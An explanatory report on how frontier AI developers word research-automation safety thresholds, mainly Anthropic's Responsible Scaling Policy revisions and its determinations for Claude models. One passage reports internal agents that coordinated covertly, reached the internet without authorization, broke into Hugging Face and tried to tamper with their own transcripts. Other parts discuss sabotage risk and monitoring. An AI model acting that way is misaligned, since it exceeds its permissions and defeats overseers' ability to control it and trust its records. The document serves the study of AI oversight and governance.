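# Could or does: how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind word and apply their AI research automation thresholds

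## What a research automation threshold is, and two ways to word one

A research automation threshold is a point at which an AI developer promises stronger safeguards because its models can carry out AI research or have already sped it up. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) each publish at least one. The companies word their thresholds differently, with some based on what a model can do and others on what has happened since people started using it. A model can meet a threshold based on ability long before it meets one based on effects.

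These thresholds appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers describe the stronger safeguards they will apply when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. By December 2025, twelve companies had written one, and nine of those twelve set capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds.

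A framework's threshold is the level at which safeguards have to change, and its trigger is the sentence that defines when a model has reached that level. A capability determination is the developer's published decision on whether a given model has reached the threshold. For example, Anthropic determined in the February 2026 notes to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It acknowledged in the same notes that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

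No test directly measures "automates a researcher", so developers use proxy evaluations, tests whose scores stand in for the threshold, such as a set of coding problems or a task of reproducing a published experiment. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such tests leave out much of what research involves, including vague objectives, long projects and coordination between teams. A rising score can show that automation is getting closer, but not how far off it is.

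### Why developers treat automated research as a danger

Most thresholds in these frameworks concern an attacker who uses a model to build a weapon or break into a network. Automated AI research could lead to harm without an attacker, and in more than one way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats it as making the other dangers worse, because new capabilities arrive sooner and defenders have less time to prepare. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly says that a major acceleration in AI research could create new risks, including loss of human control of the AI system itself, so quickly that the company's current oversight practices would no longer catch them.

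In an August 2026 report, the think tank IFP separates two worries about automated AI research. Automation could bring forward dangers that would otherwise come later, and it could weaken the human oversight that would contain them. On timing, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine. They estimate that once models reach expert level at AI research, one developer's computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ.

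Chan, Padarath and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automated researchers produce more code, experiments and decisions per day to review, while the human staff may shrink or lose the hands-on knowledge that lets them spot errors. Other effects narrow the gap: AI systems leave detailed logs, developers can monitor them continuously in a way no employee would accept, and staff who no longer write routine code have more time for review. Nobody knows yet which effects will be larger.

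Oversight has already failed on a large scale at least once. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that OpenAI ran roughly 1,200 internal agents on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

### Could, does, and is expected to

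A capability wording ("could") applies as soon as a model is able to do something, whether or not anyone uses it that way. An invented example would be: *The model can do all the work of a newly hired research engineer without help.* A realized wording ("does") applies only once an effect has appeared: *Use of the model has doubled the speed of the company's AI progress compared with 2024.* A projection clause widens a realized wording so that a forecast counts as well: *or the company expects it to do so within six months.*

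In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction. They define "R&D automatability" as the point where AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers. They add that AI could reach this point without R&D being automated, since slow adoption or regulation could keep people in those jobs. A threshold's wording therefore affects which models meet it. Anterola and colleagues found this in the companies' cybersecurity thresholds, where the same model could meet OpenAI's High level, which depends on ability, but not Google DeepMind's, which depends on additional expected harm.

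A model may be able to speed up research before it actually does, so tests of ability can serve as a leading indicator, while a measured speedup is a lagging one, appearing only once research has accelerated. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold based on the observed rate of progress. They acknowledge that this measure lags, because the improvement from one model to the next happened before the newer model could help with any research, so the measurement misses whatever that model later contributes. They accept the delay because they want a minimum that every company would be willing to adopt.

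A realized wording also misses an unused model. If a developer trained a model that could replace its research staff but kept it switched off, progress would not speed up and the trigger would not apply, even though a thief who copied the model could use it immediately. A projection clause recovers some of the lost warning time, but it makes the trigger depend on a forecast, and people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about the forecast.

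A threshold's wording does not settle what evidence a developer uses to decide whether a model has crossed it. When a threshold is worded in terms of what a model could do, the developer can still look at what its staff have achieved with the model, reasoning that a model able to replace them would have had some visible effect on their work. It can also use test scores to judge a threshold worded in terms of actual effects, if it has no good measure of progress. Whether either inference holds depends on what has to happen before a model's ability affects research.

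### The chain from ability to faster progress

If a model can do a research task, staff may use it for that task, which may let each researcher produce more and so speed up AI progress. Developers can look for evidence at several of these steps. Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, recommended in a talk that developers test whether models can complete hard research tasks alone, measure the productivity of employees who use them, and track the pace of software progress.

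Staff may not use everything a model can do. A developer may restrict access for security reasons, or require human approval before a model does something it is able to do, such as launch a large training run. Adoption may also be slow because people have to change how they work, though it has lately been fast at the leading companies. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code by May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The share of the company's R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was much smaller, at 26 percent in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

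Even when researchers use AI, their output may not rise by much, because somebody has to check the results. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run more efficiently, than where they are hard to check, as in designing a new model architecture. They also collect existing productivity figures. Technical workers in a METR survey put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times, Anthropic reported roughly 4 times with its Claude Mythos Preview model, and the lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. These figures measure different things, and the economists find the magnitudes hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that people reporting their own gains may overrate a new tool at first and underrate it once they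 take it for granted.

The last step, from more output per researcher to faster progress, is the least certain, because testing new ideas takes experiments that need computing power. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in mental labor. The researchers still expected computing power for experiments to hold progress back, though they thought the extra labor could get considerably more out of each experiment.

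Data have not settled how tight that limit is. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models and reaches opposite answers. In the baseline model, labor can readily replace computing power, but in the alternative, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, extra labor achieves little without more computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues name further obstacles, including ideas that get harder to find, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can take three months or more.

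Measurements of progress also conflict. IFP reports that Anthropic's benchmarking puts its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend of capability growth, but independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Progress can also accelerate without help from AI if a developer buys more chips or hires more people, so even an undisputed acceleration would not prove that the rest of the chain was in place.

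### Two illustrative calculations

Two small calculations show how much of a gain can get lost along the way. The numbers are illustrative and describe no actual company.

Suppose that a researcher spends half the time coding and half waiting for experiments, and that a model makes the coding ten times as fast. Work that used to take 1 unit of time now takes 0.5 for the waiting and 0.05 for the coding, so the overall speedup is

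1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8.

This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about adding processors to a task. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies its general form to work with AI agents. If a fraction p of the work goes N times as fast, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N) times as fast and can never exceed 1 / (1 − p). Here the limit is 2, even if coding took no time. If reviewing the model's code adds a tenth of the original working time, the total becomes 0.65 of the original and the speedup falls to about 1.5. The calculation assumes that the researcher sits idle while experiments run. Someone who used that time to start other projects would gain more, if there was enough computing power for them.

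Now suppose, for easy arithmetic, that with computing power fixed, the rate of AI progress varies with the square root of research labor. Doubling the rate then takes four times the labor, because the square root of 4 is 2, and a fivefold rate takes 25 times the labor. One reason to expect a relationship like this is that researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's efforts. Economists represent this duplication with a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, an exponent on research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress whenever this exponent is below 1; a square root is an exponent of one half. Other models impose a hard ceiling. One example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* caps progress at about 32 times its present speed if computing power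 stays the same, however much labor a developer adds.

If each researcher produces 1.8 times as much, and that counts as 1.8 times the labor, progress speeds up by a factor of the square root of 1.8, or about 1.35. Together, the two calculations imply that a tenfold gain in coding makes progress roughly a third faster. So it matters whether a trigger that mentions "doubling" refers to researchers' output or to AI progress. That ambiguity led Anthropic to clarify its own wording in April 2026.

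A company could also pass a threshold for faster progress while still well short of self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without extra staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would happen if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, and they think it has been rising.

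### Questions to put to any trigger

Six questions bring out what a trigger requires.

- Which verb? "Can" makes a capability wording, "has" a realized one, and "expects" a projection clause. Where a trigger joins two conditions with "or", the one that a model meets earlier decides.
- Which quantity? It may be a task, a whole job, the productivity of researchers or the rate of progress. In the calculations above, the same model made coding 10 times as fast, researchers 1.8 times as productive and progress 1.35 times as fast.
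- How large a change? A trigger may name a multiple, such as two or five, or use an adjective such as "substantial", which leaves the size to the developer's judgment.
- Against which baseline? Past years can serve, or an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI. Anterola and colleagues argue for a fixed period, because a baseline that moves up with recent progress could hide a steady acceleration indefinitely.
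- For how long? A fivefold pace for three months and a doubled pace for a year both yield one extra year of progress at the old rate, but the fivefold pace could be a brief spurt that stalls once AI has improved the parts of the work it is good at.
- On what evidence? A determination may rest on proxy evaluations, staff surveys or a trend in benchmark scores, and where the trigger requires that AI caused the change, the developer also has to rule out extra chips and extra staff. Precise wording does not settle this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Anthropic with a fairly exact numerical definition of "dramatic acceleration" in its 2025 policy, and faults the company for not indicating how it would measure it.

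## Anthropic's wording: from replacing a junior researcher to doubling the rate of progress

Anthropic added a threshold for automated AI research to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024 (version 2.0) and has reworded it four times since. Under the 2024 wording, a model could cross the threshold if it could do one junior researcher's job. Under the current wording, Anthropic's models cross it if they can replace the company's entire research staff, or if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of the rate of AI progress.

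| Version | In force from | Replacing researchers | Accelerating progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Able to automate an entry-level researcher | Able to cause dramatic acceleration |
| 2.1 and 2.2 | March 2025 | Same ability, now called AI R&D-4 | AI R&D-5: two average years of growth in one year, "observed or projected" |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No test | A model "could compress" two years of progress into one |
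| 3.1 to 3.3 | April 2026 | Able to replace all research staff at competitive cost | "Observe or expect" twice the rate without AI |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Same as 3.1 | "Observe or expect" twice the rate without AI and twice the fastest past rate |

The policy page that Anthropic (2026) last updated on December 2 lists version 3.4 as the current one.

### One threshold becomes two

Version 1.0 required stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without human help. In version 2.0, Anthropic made that ability only a checkpoint for further testing and added the research threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) gives two reasons for the addition in its changelog: models that speed up AI development could advance faster than the company can evaluate them, and a model that can automate AI research may soon be able to automate research in other fields.

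Under Version 2.0, a model met the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely or cause dramatic acceleration in AI scaling. Both conditions concern what a model could do, but they describe very different models. A company could replace its junior staff and still progress at the old pace if computing power or senior researchers' judgment set the limit. Anthropic was then still defining the thresholds that would call for ASL-4, the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, which are numbered sets of safeguards.

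In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, Anthropic made the two capabilities separate thresholds. AI R&D-4 is the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher", and AI R&D-5 is the "ability to cause dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". The numbering is confusing because AI R&D-4 requires ASL-3 security and AI R&D-5 requires ASL-4.

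AI R&D-4 depends on what a model can do, not on whether Anthropic has replaced anybody or what the model would cost to run. The word "fully" makes the threshold harder to meet, since a model that did nearly all of a junior researcher's work but needed a colleague to check the results would arguably fall short. "Entry-level" and "remote-only" make it easier to meet by excluding senior judgment and work that must be done in person.

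The burden of proof lowered the effective threshold further. Under version 2.1, Anthropic had to make a case that a model was sufficiently far below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. A footnote anticipates a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company still cannot rule it out. If a model could not yet carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, Anthropic would consider both research thresholds ruled out. Once a model passed that checkpoint, the company had to start testing for the thresholds themselves.

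### Thirty-five squared

AI R&D-5 is harder to classify because its heading describes an ability but its definition describes a trend. Anthropic would treat the threshold as crossed if it "observed or projected" a year in which the effective training compute of the world's most capable model grew as much as in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. "Observed" makes this a realized wording, and "projected" adds a projection clause.

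Effective compute is a single measure of the gains from larger training runs and better methods. Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the calculations, a training run of the same size has twice the effective compute. Under Anthropic's definition, effective compute has increased K-fold when performance on relevant tasks has improved as much as it would have if the developer had trained the older model with K times the compute.

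Anthropic estimated past growth by multiplying three yearly factors: 4.2 for the compute that goes into training leading models, 2.8 for more efficient algorithms, and 3 for improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning. That gives

4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35.

This growth compounds, so two years of it multiplies effective compute by 35 × 35 = 1,225, which Anthropic rounds to about 1,000. Doubling the yearly figure to 70 would be a much weaker test, because effective compute already grows 70-fold in a little over 14 months at the old pace.

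The calculation is rough. Anthropic calls the factor of 3 an informal estimate, and says elsewhere in the same document that it has no metric for the effect of such improvements. Squaring the factor magnifies any error in it. A factor of 2 would put the trigger at about 550-fold growth in a year, and a factor of 4 would put it at about 2,200-fold. Anthropic also calls measuring effective compute an open research question and reserves the right to switch to another metric.

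The definition refers to the world's most capable model, whoever built it. A rival that bought enormous numbers of chips could therefore produce a 1,000-fold jump that fits the definition, even if no AI system had contributed to it. The heading requires a model that can *cause* the acceleration, but the definition underneath does not. Conversely, an unused model that could transform research would fit the heading, but it would fit the definition only if Anthropic projected what would happen once people used it. Anthropic left decisions about unintended ambiguities to its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, and said it would aim to clarify the text in the next update.

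The reference to the world's best model also makes measurement harder, since Anthropic may have to estimate the effective compute of a model it did not train.

### Version 3.0: "could compress"

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that can fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate, the work of large and highly skilled research teams. The threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as AI, energy, robotics or weapons development. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because it expects models to be strongest there and finds their abilities easier to assess.

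Under Anthropic's working definition, the threshold is reached when the company judges that one of its models "could compress" two years of AI progress, at the average rate for 2018 to 2024, into one year. "Could compress" describes an ability, so a model could pass this test while unused, with no observed or forecast change in the pace of progress. This is the only one of Anthropic's acceleration tests since March 2025 for which that is true. The definition keeps the earlier baseline years but drops effective compute and the figure of 1,000, and it gives no unit for "AI progress".

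Anthropic also dropped the test for replacing an entry-level researcher. Two weeks earlier, it had responded to the growing difficulty of ruling out AI R&D-4 by pointing to a commitment it made when it launched Claude Opus 4.5. It had promised that for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, it would write a report on the risk that the model sabotages the company's work, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold.

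Sabotage was the main worry behind AI R&D-4, and version 3.0 gives it a separate threshold called "high-stakes sabotage opportunities". This threshold applies when people rely heavily on an AI system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge, so that it could plausibly raise the odds of a later catastrophe. A system could meet the threshold without being able to do any researcher's whole job.

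This is probably an improvement for misalignment, since a model's access and capacity for deception bear more directly on sabotage than whether it could do a junior researcher's job. But nothing has replaced AI R&D-4 as a warning of automated research. Anthropic says in version 3.0 that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding safeguards. It repeats this in version 3.4 but has not added any.

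### Version 3.1: aggregate capabilities

Readers soon noticed that "compress two years" could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity. Doubling productivity is much easier, because extra research output only partly turns into faster progress. In April 2026 Anthropic said that it meant aggregate capabilities and had changed the text to make that clear.

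Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) illustrates the point with new numbers. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective scale grows ninefold, and a year at double the rate brings about 81-fold growth. The company presents these figures only as an example, and they leave out the post-training factor from 2025. Whether 81-fold growth counts as doubling depends on the baseline, since against the old one of 35-fold a year it is only about 1.2 times the normal pace.

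Anthropic described the edit as minor on its website. In the document's changelog, it called the changes mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. "Substantive" is the better description, because the trigger now works differently.

Anthropic changed the acceleration test from what a model could do to what is happening or expected to happen. It now considers the test met when "we observe or expect" double the rate of progress. This restores the combination of observation and projection from AI R&D-5, but not its heading about ability. Anthropic does not say how far ahead it may look or how confident it has to be.

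The baseline changed as well. Progress was previously compared with the rate from 2018 to 2024, and is now compared with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". One advantage of the new baseline is that a developer can't cross the threshold just by tripling its spending on chips, because that also raises the rate expected without AI. But past growth is on record, while Anthropic has to estimate the rate without AI. The higher its estimate of what its researchers would have achieved unaided, the smaller the speedup from AI appears.

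Version 3.1 also adds a condition on causes, which the definition of AI R&D-5 lacked. It must be plausible that the automation of research or engineering, rather than extra staff, compute or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, which makes sense for a warning. But the sentence that introduces the acceleration test sets a stricter standard, that the reasons for the acceleration "likely relate" to automation. An evaluator who thought automation had a 30 percent chance of being a major cause might conclude that the detailed condition was met but the introductory one was not.

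Finally, Anthropic brought back the replacement of researchers as a second way to meet the threshold. The threshold is now also met if its models "would be able to fully substitute" for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The models only have to be capable of this, so Anthropic would not have to actually replace anyone. A model that could do every junior researcher's job but not the senior ones would have met AI R&D-4 in 2025 but would not meet this condition. A model that could replace the entire staff at ten times the cost would not meet it either, although a state that stole such a model might accept that cost.

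Because "or" connects the two routes, a company meets the threshold as soon as it reaches either one. AI can make research much faster while people stay in charge of it, so one would expect the acceleration route to come first, and it did. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US securities regulators in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, one day after saying that its newest released model did not seem close to replacing the research staff.

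### Version 3.4: a second baseline

Versions 3.2 and 3.3, from April and May 2026, did not change the research trigger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, changed it again to deal with a case that had come up in discussion, in which AI progress as a whole is steady or slowing down but would be far slower without AI tools. Such a case could cross the threshold under version 3.1, which compared progress only with a world without AI, but Anthropic decided that it should not.

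The rate of progress now has to be double the rate expected without AI and also double the fastest rate of "extended progress" that Anthropic has observed without significant AI contributions. Extended means over at least three model generations. In symbols, let *r* be the rate of progress, *c* the rate expected without AI, and *h* the fastest extended rate from before AI contributed much. Version 3.1 required *r* ≥ 2*c*, while version 3.4 requires

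*r* ≥ 2 × max(*c*, *h*).

Suppose a company's capabilities used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. Chips have since become scarce, so the company would improve by only 5 points a year without AI, but with AI it still improves by 10. That is twice the rate without AI, which meets the numerical part of version 3.1. Version 3.4 requires 20 points, because the rate must also be twice the old pace of 10. If the company had instead bought more chips and could improve by 12 points a year without AI, both versions would require 24.

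Version 3.4 also requires that even greater acceleration seem "likely" if the trend continues, whereas version 3.1 required only that a continuation "could lead to even greater acceleration". Both edits add or tighten conditions, so a company can meet version 3.1 without meeting version 3.4, but not the reverse.

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI progress speeds up further AI progress. The company argues that if slower growth in chips keeps cancelling out AI's contribution, one might expect the trend to continue at the same pace rather than accelerate. This argument holds for the danger of runaway progress but is weaker for the oversight gap that Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe, because the difficulty of reviewing AI's work depends on how much of the work AI does. In the invented company, where AI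 accounts for half of all progress, managers may have lost track of much of the research even though the pace has not changed. Anthropic says that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

People outside Anthropic have disagreed with how it applied the new wording. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded in early November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models from mid-July had done so. Zinner objects instead to what "expect" allows. Outsiders can examine an acceleration that has shown up in data, but Anthropic withheld some of its forecasts as confidential, and its filing does not specify which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Zinner grants,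 however, that waiting for a benchmark trend would mean deciding after the research in question was over.

### What Anthropic has to do once it crosses

The safeguards have changed at least as much as the trigger. Under version 2.1, a model that reached AI R&D-4 required the ASL-3 Security Standard. This standard protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft by most attackers without a state's resources, such as criminals and corporate spies. Anthropic also had to write an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which covers theft by states, and Anthropic expected to need an affirmative case at that level too.

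In version 2.0, Anthropic expected to need more than ASL-3 security for either ability, and especially for dramatic acceleration. After version 2.1 split the two abilities into separate thresholds, only dramatic acceleration called for more. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) left both research thresholds unchanged but excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at AI R&D-4 generally comes from a model committing sabotage inside the company, which does not depend on anyone stealing the weights.

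If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not put in place at once, the company had to find interim measures of equal strength. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model from use or, where security was the problem, delete its weights. It also had to pause training any model of comparable or greater capability until ASL-3 security was ready. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, while acknowledging the risk and pressing the US government to regulate.

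In version 3.0 Anthropic turned that exception into the structure of the policy. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plan for the research threshold, unchanged in version 3.4, includes:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and for suspicious behavior by staff or models
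- systematic alignment assessments that draw on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs together
- Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one outside expert

The recommendations for the industry are stricter. A developer past the threshold should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make even attackers backed by a leading state significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. The developer should also argue that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm on their own, and treat its evidence with suspicion, since AI systems may have produced or manipulated much of it. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that it "cannot commit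 to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research institute for AI governance. Anthropic defends the change as a response to competition, arguing that if one developer stops while others continue with weak protections, the others set the pace and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. The company concedes that this situation had not yet arisen when it rewrote the policy. It also found lists of specific controls too rigid for future models, and now prefers to state what a developer should be able to argue.

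Anthropic kept some commitments to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the research threshold. If it has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. If at least one close competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite, neither commitment applies, and Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

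Crossing the threshold has one definite procedural effect. When a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give a nearly complete version to at least one external reviewer, who publishes an assessment.

The technical measures, by contrast, begin before the trigger is met. Anthropic had launched its security research projects by April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed its goal for internal testing on October 6, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties for safeguards against biological weapons. Both dates fall before November, when the company declared the threshold met. Zinner notes that the company said at the time that it was still "evaluating the implications".

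## How Anthropic has applied its threshold to Claude models

Anthropic judged that no Claude model in the table below met its research automation threshold. But on November 10, 2026, it declared the threshold met because of its overall pace and the models it expected to build. It publishes these decisions in system cards, which describe the tests of a new model, and in risk reports, which cover all its models over several months. At first, most of the evidence came from tests of what a model could do. Once models began to pass those tests, Anthropic relied more on what its staff reported and on how fast its models were improving.

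| Date | Model | Decision | Evidence of what it could do | Evidence of what had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Does not cross AI R&D-4 | Research task suites | Staff survey, monitoring for signs of acceleration |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Threat model does not apply | Staff experience with the model | Gains above trend, credited to human researchers |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Speedup below a factor of 2 | Task suites, now saturated | Indicators of acceleration |
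| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Risk low | Well below human researchers | Speedup in line with the trend |
| November 9, 2026 | Mythos 5.2 | Not met, but "uncertain" | Not close to replacing the research staff | Trend in capability scores |

### Opus 4 to Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied ASL-3 safeguards for the first time because of the risk from biological weapons. It judged the model to be below the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Much of the evidence came from suites of research and engineering tasks, which help show what a model could do.

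Such suites can show that a model falls short of the threshold, because a model that can't solve problems a junior researcher solves routinely can't replace that researcher. A high score can't show that a model has crossed the threshold, because the model might pass every task in the suite and still fail at a month-long project. Once the best models score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation, the suite can no longer rule out that they have crossed it.

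*wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, discussed an Anthropic system card in which all the evaluations of AI research were close to saturation. Anthropic had also asked heavy users of the model how much it sped them up, and they reported a median speedup of 2x and a mean of over 3x. wunan suspected that they were overestimating, as participants in an earlier METR study had, but noted that the figures, if accurate, would put progress ahead of even the most aggressive forecasts.

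Anthropic acknowledged in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that it was becoming harder to rule out AI R&D-4 with confidence. On February 10, 2026, it announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that reaching this conclusion required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic published the promised sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6 the same day. Such a report covers similar issues to the affirmative case that AI R&D-4 would have required, so Anthropic did much of that work without having to decide whether the model had reached the threshold, a question it found hard to answer.

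### Asking the staff

About two pages of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cover how staff used the models and what the models could do for automated research. Much of the evidence was not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal research task suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff about their use of the models.

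METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing problems with the sample, the coarseness of the questions and the way Anthropic framed them. Its own research had also shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation in its argument.

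That objection applies to any survey limited to questions about replacement. In such a survey, staff judge whether a model is able to do a junior colleague's job, but they don't report its effect on how much they get done. Research might be running at twice its old speed even if every respondent said the model couldn't replace a colleague.

Reports of the effect have also been hard to interpret. Anthropic estimated the productivity gain from Claude Mythos Preview at roughly fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one straightforward reading, which is that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its current AI tools and having no AI but getting four hours' work from every technical employee in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered a gain that large very unlikely. Under the square-root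 relation used earlier, a true fourfold gain in labor would have doubled the rate of progress, so Anthropic would already have been at its threshold in the spring.

Counting code avoids the problem of self-reports, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that its eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the true gain from that rise. If each line is as good and as concise as before 2025, coding agents alone have more than doubled productivity per researcher in every economic model that Kwa tried. Others at METR disagree. Even if Kwa is right, the estimate is of productivity, and since April 2026 Anthropic's trigger has been about the rate of progress.

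### Above the trend with Mythos Preview

The trend in capability scores became important with Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's evaluations, the company found that the model's gains exceeded the previous trend, credited them to advances by human researchers, and decided that its threat model for automated research did not apply.

The trend was evidence of progress that had already happened, and Anthropic's decision depended on its explanation for that progress. Because the threshold's current wording concerns causes, the company has to establish why its models are improving as well as how fast. Outsiders can check the scores of released models, but they have much less evidence for checking the explanation.

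In June, the outside evaluator METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities with the tasks it had. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. METR's results were consistent with the model being roughly on the existing trend, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported this.

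### August 2026: just under two

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also covers unreleased models, including one the company calls Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than Mythos. A company can use such a model for its own research without selling it, so decisions made only at public releases would leave out part of the acceleration.

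Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was less confident in that rating because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. Anthropic relied instead on leading indicators of how much AI was speeding up its research.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the report, which differ in tone. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested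 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

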